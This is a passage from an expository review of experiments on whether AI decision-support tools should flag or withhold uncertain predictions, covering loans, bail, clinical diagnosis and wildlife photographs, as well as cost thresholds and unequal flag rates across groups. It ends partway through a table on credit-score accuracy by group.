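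False alarms also made people doubt the cases without an alarm, much as friction on mathematics questions discouraged people from consulting the model about biology. If a warning system's only errors are false alarms, it is always right when it signals safety. Participants still needlessly bought protection 28% of the time after such a signal, compared with 5% when the system was never wrong.

A tool's errors are usually rare as well, so a bank manager who makes the same mistake would choose a flag that marks too many correct predictions. Ugarov and colleagues suspect that people may choose an oversensitive warning and later learn to ignore it, although a 45-minute experiment was too short to test this. They recommend presenting error rates more clearly, and cite evidence that medical professionals make better decisions when they see expected frequencies. A manager may be less impressed by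 a flag that "catches 60% of errors and marks 27% of correct predictions" after reading that 240 of its 300 flags will be on correct predictions.

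## Flagging an uncertain prediction or withholding it

Once the bank has set its uncertainty threshold, it has to decide what officers will see when a prediction exceeds it. If the bank flags the prediction, the officer can still use whatever information it contains, but may also anchor on the "high risk" label. If the bank withholds it, the officer sees only that the model has abstained, which removes both the anchor and the information.

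The wider the band of scores the bank withholds, the more information the officer loses. Suppose the officer has evidence that the model lacks, and this evidence is twice as likely to turn up for someone who will repay as for someone who will default. It lowers the risk of default from 52% to 35% for our applicant, but only from 68% to 52% for a riskier one. If the officer treats every withheld score as 50%, they estimate a 33% risk for both applicants and lend to both. Withholding scores between 45% and 55% would hide very little information, but an entropy threshold of 0.9 bits hides every score from 32% to 68%.

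Developers usually estimate the benefit of withholding by simulation. They collect the model's predictions and people's unaided decisions on the same cases, then calculate how accurate the two would be together. If the system withholds a share d of the cases, the estimate is

(1 − d) × accuracy on the other cases + d × people's unaided accuracy on the withheld cases.

The last term assumes that people who learn the model has abstained will decide as they would without a model. A similar assumption underlies the rule Cohen and colleagues calculated for visual puzzles, which kept the participant's answer unless the AI's top choice had a clear lead.

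### Deferred wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model scored each photograph for the presence of an animal, and the system passed those with mid-range scores to a person. In simulation, passing on about 1% of photographs made the model and a person together more accurate than the model alone (97.2%) or one person alone (96.1%). It also cut the human work from roughly 300 hours a month to three.

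The researchers then asked 198 online participants to judge 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Each participant judged 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Showing the notice alone corresponds to withholding the prediction, and showing both comes closest to flagging it as uncertain.

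| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% correct | about 57% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two figures in the right-hand column are derived from the published averages. The simulation's assumption was wrong in a helpful way, because people were 3.5 points more accurate with the notice alone than with no message. Bondi and colleagues think the notice led participants to expect a hard photograph and concentrate, but this is a guess because they didn't record how long people looked. The notice may also have worked because it appeared on only half the photographs. In the real workflow, people see only deferred photographs, and a notice on all of them might soon lose its effect.

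When participants saw a wrong prediction without a notice, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. On the same kind of photograph, accuracy in the other three conditions averaged 50.6%. Those three included the condition closest to a flag, so the notice seems to have stopped wrong predictions from misleading people. But it also seems to have kept them from benefiting from right predictions, because their overall accuracy was hardly better than with no message.

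Participants showed little ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. Without a notice, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong. The drop was larger than the gain mainly because more people would have disagreed with the wrong predictions to begin with. People working alone gave the model's answer for about two thirds of the photographs it got right, compared with half of those it got wrong. Of the answers that would have differed from the model's, the prediction changed about 15% when it was right and 17% when it was wrong.

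At these rates, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right in more than about 63% of the deferred cases. It was right in 58% of all the deferred photographs in the test data. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every task or level of expertise. The break-even figure would certainly differ for loans, but a bank could do the same calculation with its own data.

### Clinicians who had to decide for themselves

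A patient struggling to breathe may have several illnesses at once, so a system can show its prediction for one illness and withhold its prediction for another. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

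All 259 clinicians in the study handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that gave each illness a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see every score. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of some scores.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, deliberately including a few correct ones (about one in ten) to imitate an imperfect system. Still, no working system could select errors this well. In the bank example from the previous section, 80% of the flagged predictions were right. The experiment therefore gave withholding an unusually good chance to help.

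| For the 28 withheld predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the illness | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the illness | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI, but clinicians missed as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Missed treatments rose from 31% without AI to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but that change was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues compared each design only with the unaided cases, so they did not test whether the five-point advantage of withholding predictions over showing them was significant.

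Withholding looks better when judged by diagnoses. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen as their main outcome before collecting data, recovered almost completely. Clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses when the model deferred and 39% when they worked alone, but that difference could be due to chance. The best evidence that clinicians acted differently when the model deferred than when they had no AI therefore comes from their treatment decisions, which the researchers made the focus of the paper because treatment is what affects patients.

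Some clinicians may have taken a missing score for heart failure to mean that the patient didn't have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this with a knowledge check. Before the AI cases, clinicians in the withholding group had to choose the meaning of a deferral from three options, and they could continue only after choosing correctly. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the illness, and that clinicians should make their own assessment. Passing the check shows that clinicians could recognise the correct answer, but not that they applied it when reviewing a patient's file.

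The scores that remained may be another cause, since a doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia has an explanation for the breathlessness and may look less hard for heart failure. This couldn't happen with the photographs, because participants had only one question to answer about each. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). Signalling a hard case may have helped the wildlife participants by making them concentrate, but it did not bring clinicians' treatment decisions up to their unaided level.

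Clinicians still used the remaining predictions when the system withheld some. Where the model was mostly right, their treatment decisions were correct 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% when the system withheld some.

The results differed between groups of clinicians, though the researchers did not test these differences for significance. Among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, seeing wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 18 points, and withholding predictions restored 13 of those points. Among the 191 physicians, accuracy fell by ten points, and withholding restored two. In both groups, missed treatments rose by ten or eleven points when predictions were withheld.

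Clinicians who had already used decision support tools returned to their unaided accuracy, and their missed treatments rose by only two points, compared with 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools. Practice with these tools may teach people what an abstention means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain their recovery, because physicians as a whole recovered less than other clinicians.

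These figures give a rough idea of how selective a system must be about withholding predictions. Showing predictions raised accuracy by five points where the model was mostly right and lowered it by 12 where it was mostly wrong. If clinicians responded to an abstention by deciding as they do alone, withholding would improve accuracy whenever fewer than about 71% of the hidden predictions were right. But where the model was mostly wrong, clinicians were only 55% accurate after an abstention, compared with 62% alone, so hiding a wrong prediction gained five points, not 12. This lowers the threshold to 50%, and it would be lower still if abstentions also harmed decisions where the model would have been right.

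At least half of a calibrated model's uncertain predictions are right, so withholding them could look beneficial in a simulation but do no good in practice. The margins of error around all these percentages are wide, so the gap between 71% and 50% matters more than either figure. The experiment also had no group that saw the wrong predictions flagged as uncertain. It shows that withholding wrong predictions may be better than presenting them unflagged, but flagging them might have worked as well.

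### When overruling the tool costs the officer

People may follow a borderline prediction for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A loan officer who lends despite a "high risk" label may have to explain the decision to an auditor if the borrower defaults, but is unlikely to hear about a good borrower turned away because of the label. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) treat this difference as an extra penalty for being wrong after overruling the tool.

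Let c₁ be the cost to the bank of refusing someone who would have repaid, and c₂ the cost of lending to someone who defaults. The bank wants its officer to refuse when the probability of default is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the tool recommends refusal, and the officer expects an additional personal cost Δ from a default, the officer will refuse when the probability is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

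When all three costs are equal, the cut-off falls from 50% to 33%. An officer who has weighed everything and puts our applicant's risk at 40% will refuse a loan that the bank would want to make. The officer already understands the uncertainty, so displaying it more clearly would not change the decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose different remedies for labels and scores. If the officer sees only "high risk" or "low risk", the tool can add a neutral third label for borderline cases. Three labels carry more information than two, and the officer has no recommendation to overrule in the neutral cases. If the officer sees the full score, the tool can withhold scores near the cut-off. This removes information, so officers who were not reluctant to overrule the tool make worse decisions.

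One of their examples shows how much this might matter. The tool and the officer each have one clue, and each clue is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The probability of default is the average of the two clues. Setting the three costs equal and choosing the best band to withhold gives these error rates:

| What the officer sees | Wrong decisions, no extra cost | Wrong decisions, with extra cost |
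|---|---|---|
| No scores | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Every score | 33.3% | 34.9% |
| Every score outside 40–60% | 33.6% | 34.0% |

Withholding the middle scores undoes about half the harm caused by officers' extra fear of overruling the tool, but this gain amounts to less than one decision in a hundred. It would be larger if officers had more to fear.

The error rate is lowest when officers see every score and feel no added pressure to follow it. This suggests a use for flags that the model doesn't include. If the bank promised that officers would never have to justify departing from a flagged prediction, the flag could remove that pressure without hiding the score. This would work only if officers believed the promise and auditors kept it.

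### Advising people only when they need it

The systems described so far choose which predictions to hide regardless of what the person thinks. But a prediction's usefulness depends on the answer the person would otherwise give. An estimate of 50% may help someone who was about to say 0%, while a very certain estimate of 90% adds little for someone who has already said 90%.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested withholding predictions in a bail experiment with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of their release. A second model, trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions, used the case, the participant's first estimate and the algorithm's estimate to predict which estimate was more accurate. It showed the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that the algorithm was more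 accurate. It chose correctly 74% of the time and gave advice in 37% of cases.

The researchers scored each final estimate as one minus the squared error, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after a first estimate of their own | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
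| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

Withholding advice at random was worse than always giving it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases for advice. The last row uses knowledge of how each case turned out to show how much a better selection rule could add. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. With the second model's help, participants scored slightly lower than that but beat the algorithm on a measure based on plain error. They classed 23% of people who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for participants who always saw advice, but they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%.

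To copy this design, a bank would need its officers to record their own estimates before seeing the tool's, and it would need enough past decisions and outcomes to train the second model.

Participants were more likely to follow the algorithm's advice when they didn't always receive it. They adopted its exact estimate 68% of the time when it appeared at random, compared with 31% when it always appeared. Within the random group, those who happened to receive less advice followed it more. Noti and Chen suspect that people stop paying attention to advice when it always appears.

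Whether abstaining makes people more willing to accept an AI's later advice may depend on how competent they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions. One group was told that their AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, but it actually abstained twice, at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of that advice from 38% to 53%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance.

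The comparison group makes the first of these results hard to interpret. Where the other AI abstained, this group's AI recommended one of two equally good options, and if participants had already picked one of them, it recommended the other. This second-guessing may have put off confident people, which would make abstention look more persuasive than it is. The advice in this experiment was also always sound. If withholding some predictions makes officers follow the rest more closely, accuracy will improve only if the rest are sound enough to follow.

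### A plain yes or no for loan specialists

A tool can also withhold part of a prediction by replacing the score with a coarser message. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years in lending. Each judged 50 real applications, ten with each of five designs, and earned a bonus for every correct decision. The AI's score was the probability that the applicant would repay on time.

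| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Replacing the score with a yes-or-no message based on a cut-off of 50 made specialists four points more accurate and about 7% faster. The other two cut-offs brought no such gain. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant who scores 65 gets a "no", although applicants with that score usually repay.

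The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so they could have reached 82% by always following it. When they saw the full score, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the file. A coarser message hides the detail that gave them a reason to disagree. Someone with a poor impression of an applicant might override a score of 58 but follow "above 50", which could also mean 95.

The most successful design in this experiment is therefore much like the screen the loan officer started with, which shows the same label at 52% as at 95% and so hides the uncertainty that a flag would reveal. This suits people who have no useful information of their own and overrule the tool too often. An officer who does have such information would be worse off, because they couldn't tell which labels to question. McLaughlin and Spiess recommend hiding borderline scores for the opposite reason,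 because their officers follow the tool too closely.

The benefit of coarser scores may not carry over to other tasks either. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and colleagues found no such benefit when online participants checked facts.

### Choosing between them

Withholding uncertain predictions is better for accuracy than flagging them when those predictions are little better than chance, people do at least as well alone, and people can't tell which predictions to trust. The deferred photographs met all three conditions. Withholding also works better when the tool answers a single question, because no other predictions remain on the screen to steer people away from the hidden one. If officers follow the tool because they fear blame, hiding a narrow band of scores around the cut-off is worthwhile, but hiding the wide band that a typical entropy threshold produces is not.

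Flagging uncertain predictions is better than withholding them when they are still more accurate than the reviewer, or when the reviewer has separate evidence to combine with them. A prediction that is right 65% of the time is worth showing to an officer who would be right 58% of the time alone. It is also worth showing to an officer who can phone an employer or request a foreign credit report, because what the officer learns may decide a case at 52% but not one at 68%. If reviewers have neither better judgement nor extra evidence, a flag may only encourage bad overrides, and the bank would do better to give the recommendation without one.

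Most uncertainty thresholds mark many correct predictions, which favours flags because withholding would hide those predictions. The little direct evidence available favours withholding. Among these experiments, only Bondi and colleagues' compared withholding with something close to a flag. Accuracy was about three points higher with withholding, on photographs where the model did no better than chance. Withholding can also affect accuracy more for some groups than for others, and there is a legal case for flags. Later sections discuss both.

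A bank could test whether flagging or withholding uncertain predictions works better for its own loan officers by having them review past applications with known outcomes. Each application with an uncertain prediction would be randomly assigned to show the prediction with a flag, a notice that the model had abstained, or no mention of a model. Comparing the last two groups would show whether officers who are told that the model abstained decide as they would without a model, an assumption that a simulation cannot test.

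## Caution and the direction in which decisions shift

A flag on the 52% applicant might lead the loan officer to reread the bank statements, or to refuse the loan because refusing feels safer. People call both responses caution, but rereading can change the decision in either direction, depending on what the officer finds, while choosing the option that feels safer changes it in only one. For a lender or a judge, that usually means an adverse decision, one that harms the person judged, such as a denied loan or detention. Which option feels safer varies by field, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments when the model abstained.

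If refusals rise after a bank introduces flags, the extra refusals may be prudent or mistaken. To tell which, one needs a benchmark for when the bank should refuse.

### How much risk justifies refusing

The previous section gave a rule for when the bank should refuse a loan. The same rule covers any choice between a protective action, such as refusing or detaining, and a lenient one. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, the protective action costs less on average when

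p > C(wrongly protective) / [C(wrongly protective) + C(wrongly lenient)].

If the bank loses 1 unit when it refuses a good borrower and 3 units when a borrower defaults, the threshold for refusing a loan is a default risk of 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Of 100 applicants with a 20% risk, 20 will default and 80 will repay. Lending to all of them costs 60 units and refusing them all costs 80, so the bank should lend. At a 30% risk, lending costs 90 units and refusing costs 70, so it should refuse.

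A better model can't determine how bad each kind of error is. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) illustrates this with a bank whose decision rule depends on the predicted probability and on several parameters unrelated to the prediction. In public decisions, weighing these errors requires a value judgement. A court that considers wrongful detention three times as bad as wrongful release should detain only defendants whose risk is above 75%, so it should release one with a 70% risk.

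An entropy flag does not depend on how bad each mistake is. A threshold of 0.9 bits flags everyone between about 32% and 68%. At the bank, all of these applicants are above 25% and should be refused. At the court, all of these defendants are below 75% and should go free. The right decision is therefore clear in every flagged case, even though the outcome is uncertain. The flag is centred on the close decisions only when both mistakes are equally bad.

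### Counting the same doubt twice

Now suppose the officer can see a calibrated p, and the bank lowers the flag's threshold to 0.7 bits, which flags everyone between about 19% and 81%. An applicant at 20% is now flagged. The officer would otherwise have approved the loan, but refuses it because the flag suggests that the model is unsure.

This counts the same doubt twice. The 20% already expresses the model's uncertainty, and the cost of 3 units already accounts for the damage from a default. Entropy depends only on p, so the flag adds no information about whether an applicant at 20% will default. Refusing these applicants because of the flag costs the bank 80 units per hundred, compared with 60 for lending to them. The opposite mistake is just as possible. An officer who sees a flag on a 30% applicant, dismisses the estimate as unreliable and lends also costs the bank an extra 20 units per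 hundred.

A similar argument applies to uncertainty about p itself. The psychologists Hart, Cooke and Michie claimed that the margin of error around one person's risk of violence is so wide that the estimate is almost meaningless. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, replied with a story about two sisters betting on pennies. A ticket pays a dollar if the next penny drawn from a jar came from the Denver mint. One sister is 95% sure that between 16% and 24% of the pennies in the jar came from Denver. If her best estimate is 20%, she should pay up to 20 cents for the ticket, and a wider range around the same estimate would not change that price. Mossman took the numbers from real data on violent reoffending, to show that people who would bet sensibly on the pennies have no mathematical reason to discard the risk estimates.

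By the same reasoning, an officer who must decide now should treat a 20% risk the same whether its range is 10% to 35% or 18% to 22%. The width matters if the officer can investigate first or the bank can learn from the result, because a wide range suggests there is more to find out.

Mossman's argument is about arithmetic, and he agrees with readers who morally object to confining people on the principles of rational betting. A judge who shares that objection has grounds to release a high-risk defendant whether or not the prediction is flagged.

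### When a flag does add information

A flag gives the officer information when they can't see the predicted risk. Sargeant and colleagues analyse such a design, in which a yellow flag appears beside a label. With a 50% cut-off for the label and a flag threshold of 0.9 bits of entropy, a flagged "high risk" applicant has a predicted risk between 50% and 68%, and an unflagged one has a predicted risk above 68%.

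People who see only a label may need that correction. *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* reports an experiment with 155 people who had served on criminal juries. They greatly overestimated a defendant's risk of future violence when the evidence described it as "medium" without giving a figure.

Sargeant and colleagues are most worried about officers who override an uncertain favourable prediction and refuse the loan. The officer may know something the model doesn't, but may also be prejudiced or have an unwarranted dislike of uncertain predictions. But a flagged "low risk" applicant has a risk between 32% and 50%, which is above the bank's threshold of 25%, so by the bank's own costs the officer is right to refuse. The cut-off for the "low risk" label is too high. If it were lowered to 25%, the bank wouldn't have to depend on how each officer reacts to a flag.

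A flag can also add information if it is based on something other than p, such as disagreement between equally plausible models or an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. Mossman notes that the same score on a risk tool corresponds to different rates of reoffending in different places. So a flag for people from a population on which nobody has checked the tool would be useful even when p is shown. But it justifies extra refusals only if there is reason to think p is too low for these people. If p is equally likely to be too high by the same amount, the best estimate is still p. An entropy flag is no help in finding such errors, because the system calculates it from the same faulty p.

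### How a risk score changed the weight people gave to risk

Human decision-makers may not keep to a fixed threshold. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk against other aims. Their 2,140 lay participants decided either whether to detain defendants before trial or whether to approve government home improvement loans, a form of aid for people on low incomes. The experiment varied only whether participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. Half saw one, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation. These participants had read beforehand how accurate the algorithm was overall, but the screen did not show whether particular scores were more or less uncertain.

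A score can change decisions by changing how risky a person seems or how much weight people give to risk. To separate these effects, Green and Chen had about three quarters of participants make yes-or-no decisions and the rest estimate risks. They then matched each decision to the average estimate that others had given for the same defendant or applicant under the same condition, with or without the score. They didn't ask anyone for both, because asking about risk would itself have drawn attention to it.

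The table gives the modelled chance of an adverse decision at the same perceived risk.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

The perceived risk at which half the decisions are adverse roughly indicates participants' threshold. In the detention task, it was about 45% whether or not participants saw a score, but the decisions of those who saw one depended more sharply on whether a defendant's perceived risk was above or below it. In the loan task, seeing a score lowered the threshold from about 69% to 53%. By the cost formula, participants who saw no score acted as if refusing a good borrower were 2.2 times as bad as a default, while those who saw a score acted as if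 the two were almost equally bad. Participants moved towards the safer-feeling option at every level of risk only in the loan task.

Green and Chen summarise the consequences as a 1.9% increase in the racial disparity in detention and an 8.3% reduction in aid. Both figures are percentage-point differences from simulations, which compare the predicted results with what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. The gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 7.5 points instead of 5.6, an increase of about a third. The share of loans refused was 23.2% instead of 14.9%, which means about 10% fewer loans. In the experiment itself, participants refused 22.1% of loans without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' lower estimates of risk would have justified more lending, but the score didn't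 produce that increase, though it didn't clearly reduce lending either.

The racial gap in detention widened even though detention fell for both groups. Participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, so white defendants benefited more when participants became more willing to release people who seemed low-risk. People may also respond to the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, a possibility discussed in a later section.

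Another possible explanation for the loan result is that participants who made decisions used the score less than those who estimated risks. The estimators lowered their average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3% when they saw the score. They earned a bonus for accuracy and answered on the same scale as the score, while the decision-makers had neither reason to attend to it. Green and Chen reply that almost half the applicants whom estimators rated less risky with the score were refused at least as often when decision-makers saw it, which weaker influence alone can't explain. But each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without it, so chance would produce many such cases. Better evidence for their account is that the accuracy of loan decisions fell slightly with the score, from 72.2% to 70.5%, whereas even partial use of a good estimate should have raised it.

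Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score gave risk more weight, but afterwards they expressed less support for basing decisions on it. A bank that asked its officers whether flags had made them stricter might be misled in the same way.

### Doubt can push decisions both ways

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) came closer to testing a flag, because it added a statement of low confidence to a forecast that already showed its uncertainty. Across three experiments, 923 people played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with a high fire risk. They saw a chart with a band of likely wind speeds and decided whether to shut off the power in case the wind rose above 50 mph. A needless shut-off earned them 7 cents less than the right choice, and a missed danger earned them 13 cents less. Shutting off was therefore the better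 choice when the chance of wind above 50 mph was more than 7 / (7 + 13), or 35%.

In the first experiment, a line of text sometimes said that the forecasters' confidence was low or high. Low confidence made people more likely to shut off the power when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, but less likely to do so when it was 50% or 75%. High confidence made little difference at most levels of risk.

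The outcomes followed the percentages in the charts whatever the text said, so the text added no information. Both shifts moved people away from the better choice. Participants couldn't discover this because they didn't learn the outcome of each decision. Discounting a forecast is also generally sensible when its makers doubt it. People who do so move back towards what they would have believed without the forecast, which raises a low estimate and lowers a high one. The two shifts look more like discounting than a preference for safety.

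If loan officers react to flags in this way, they will refuse more applicants labelled "low risk" and fewer labelled "high risk". Total refusals can still rise. Suppose the bank flags 200 "low risk" predictions and 100 "high risk" ones, and officers reverse a tenth of each. They refuse 20 applicants they would have accepted and accept ten they would have refused, so refusals rise by ten even though the officers don't favour refusing. This kind of increase is likely where most people repay, because more flagged applicants will probably fall just below 50% than just above it.

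The other two experiments showed confidence through symbols and the look of the band. Participants associated red, yellow and green with danger much more strongly than most of the other designs, although the colours affected decisions about as much as the text did. A loan officer might similarly read a yellow flag on a file as a mark against the applicant instead of information about the model's confidence.

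### Wide ranges and unknown odds

In other experiments, showing uncertainty did make people more cautious. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar task, in which people made more risk-averse decisions when the chart showed a 95% interval rather than a 50% one. A wider band crosses the danger line sooner even when the forecast is no more dangerous, and people seem to treat the crossing as a signal to act. An officer who sees a 20% risk with a range of 10% to 35% might likewise refuse because the top of the range is above 25%. Experienced grid operators responded to the different charts much as lay people did, but they tolerated much less risk overall.

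Psychologists distinguish risk aversion, a dislike of gambles with known odds, from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are partly unknown. Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both by offering people a choice between a sure 25 cents and a lottery. In some lotteries they hid part of the odds. They described the value a person places on a lottery as

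(p − βA/2) × v^α,

where p is here the chance of winning, A is the share of the odds that is hidden and v is the prize. A person with β above zero is averse to ambiguity, and one with α below 1 is averse to risk.

The formula shows how doubt about p could lead a loan officer to refuse an applicant. Refusing avoids the gamble, as taking the sure 25 cents did. Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, and 30% of the odds are unknown in this sense. An officer with a β of 0.6 will act as if the chance of repayment were 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.3 / 2, or 71%. That puts the risk of default at 29%, above the bank's threshold, although the best estimate is still 20%.

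Such attitudes vary widely. Schmidt and Biessmann classed 41.5% of their participants as averse to both risk and ambiguity, and 31.8% as tolerant of both. The participants then judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Their tendency to trust the model too much depended significantly on their attitude to risk. Labelling a film review has no safe option, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ambiguity-averse people would deny more loans. It does suggest that two loan officers could respond quite differently to the same display.

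Showing uncertainty doesn't always make people warier of a model. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020), participants who saw the full spread of a model's possible predictions agreed with it more than those who saw no uncertainty, however wide the spread was. Perhaps the display made the model seem more competent, as explanations sometimes do.

Wording can shift decisions even when the probability stays the same. *Communicating Violence Risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and Silver, 2002) describes an experiment in which clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than when they read that violence was 20% likely. One explanation is that people find it easier to picture 20 violent patients than a percentage. Frequencies are often easier to understand, so a court that adopts them for clarity might also detain more people.

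Decision-makers who fear a particular outcome may also use doubt selectively. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, Scurich and Krauss (2013) asked mock jurors whether to confine a sex offender who had finished a prison sentence. In some versions of the case, an expert had adjusted the offender's risk score without giving a reason. Raising the score led more jurors to choose confinement, but lowering it did not lead fewer to do so. Jurors who chose confinement also found the assessment more acceptable when it indicated high risk, even though it was otherwise identical. The study tested revised scores rather than flags, but if judges treat uncertainty in the same way, they will doubt a "low risk" label and continue to trust a "high risk" one, and the shifts will no longer partly cancel out.

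### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether uncertainty flags lead lenders to deny more loans or judges to detain more people. Sargeant and colleagues consider the effect of flags on decision quality uncertain. The closest field trials varied whether a score was present, as Green and Chen's experiment did.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes one such trial in Utah, where judges did or did not receive the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. They made their first decision about release online, from written files alone, and the researchers obtained the material each judge had seen. This setup would also suit a trial that randomly flags half the uncertain scores. Researchers would need to count detentions separately for low and high scores, since opposite shifts could cancel out in the total.

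*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluates a trial of the same score in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. A flag that led this judge to rely less on the tool would therefore probably reduce the use of cash bail. In a court where judges are harsher than the tool, the same flag could increase detention.

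## Unequal flag rates across groups

Even if flags made loan officers only slightly stricter, the group flagged most often would receive most of the extra refusals. A bank that applies one entropy threshold to everyone might flag 10% of applicants in one group and 25% in another. Flagged applicants may face a second review and a longer wait. Sargeant and colleagues point out that two equally creditworthy people can go through different procedures only because the model has less data on people like one of them.

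### Why one threshold affects groups differently

With a threshold of 0.9 bits, a group's flag rate is the share of its members whose stated risk lies between about 32% and 68%. That share can differ between groups simply because the outcome is harder to predict for one of them. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) gives an example from software that predicts whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. One threshold withheld 15–18% of predictions for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Any differences by gender were small enough to be due to chance.

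Thin or noisy records can raise or lower a group's flag rate, because a calibrated model that knows little about the people in a group gives each of them a risk close to the group's average. Suppose 45% of a group defaults. With good records, the model might give half the group a 10% risk and half an 80% risk, and the bank would flag only the second half. Without useful records, everyone gets a 45% risk and is flagged. If only 20% of the group defaults, thin records can have the opposite effect. Good records might put 70% of people at a 5% risk and 30% at a 55% risk, so the bank flags 30% of the group. Without them, everyone gets a 20% risk and nobody is flagged.

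*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports what looks like a case of this second kind. In one data set, a simple model seems to have predicted a negative outcome for people with thin files so confidently that the measured uncertainty of those predictions stayed low. An entropy threshold can therefore miss the people a bank knows least about.

When a group supplies few training examples, the model learns mainly from everybody else and can be confidently wrong about people who don't fit the usual patterns. The bank's entropy flags will miss these errors.

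An overconfident model can leave uncertain predictions unflagged, as the first section showed. Miscalibration within a group can also cause needless flags, even when the model's errors cancel out across the whole population. If the model assigns a 40% risk to people in one group but only 25% of them default, the bank flags them, although the correct estimate would have an entropy of 0.81 bits, too low to trigger a flag. So equal flag rates don't prove that a system measures uncertainty equally well for both groups.

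### Noisier credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less informative American credit scores are for some groups than for others. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to data on mortgages, income, and race or ethnicity inferred from names and addresses. They checked how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on non-mortgage debt within two years. Using non-mortgage debt let them include applicants who had been turned down for a mortgage.

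The AUROC here is the chance that a random defaulter had a worse score than a random non-defaulter. It was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was wider, with 0.868 for most applicants and 0.787 for the quarter with the lowest incomes.

One possible reason is that a model trained mostly on the majority fits minorities badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own machine-learning models on 219 items from the credit files of about 365,000 applicants. The table shows the results for one type of model on applicants who were not in its training data.

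| AUROC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
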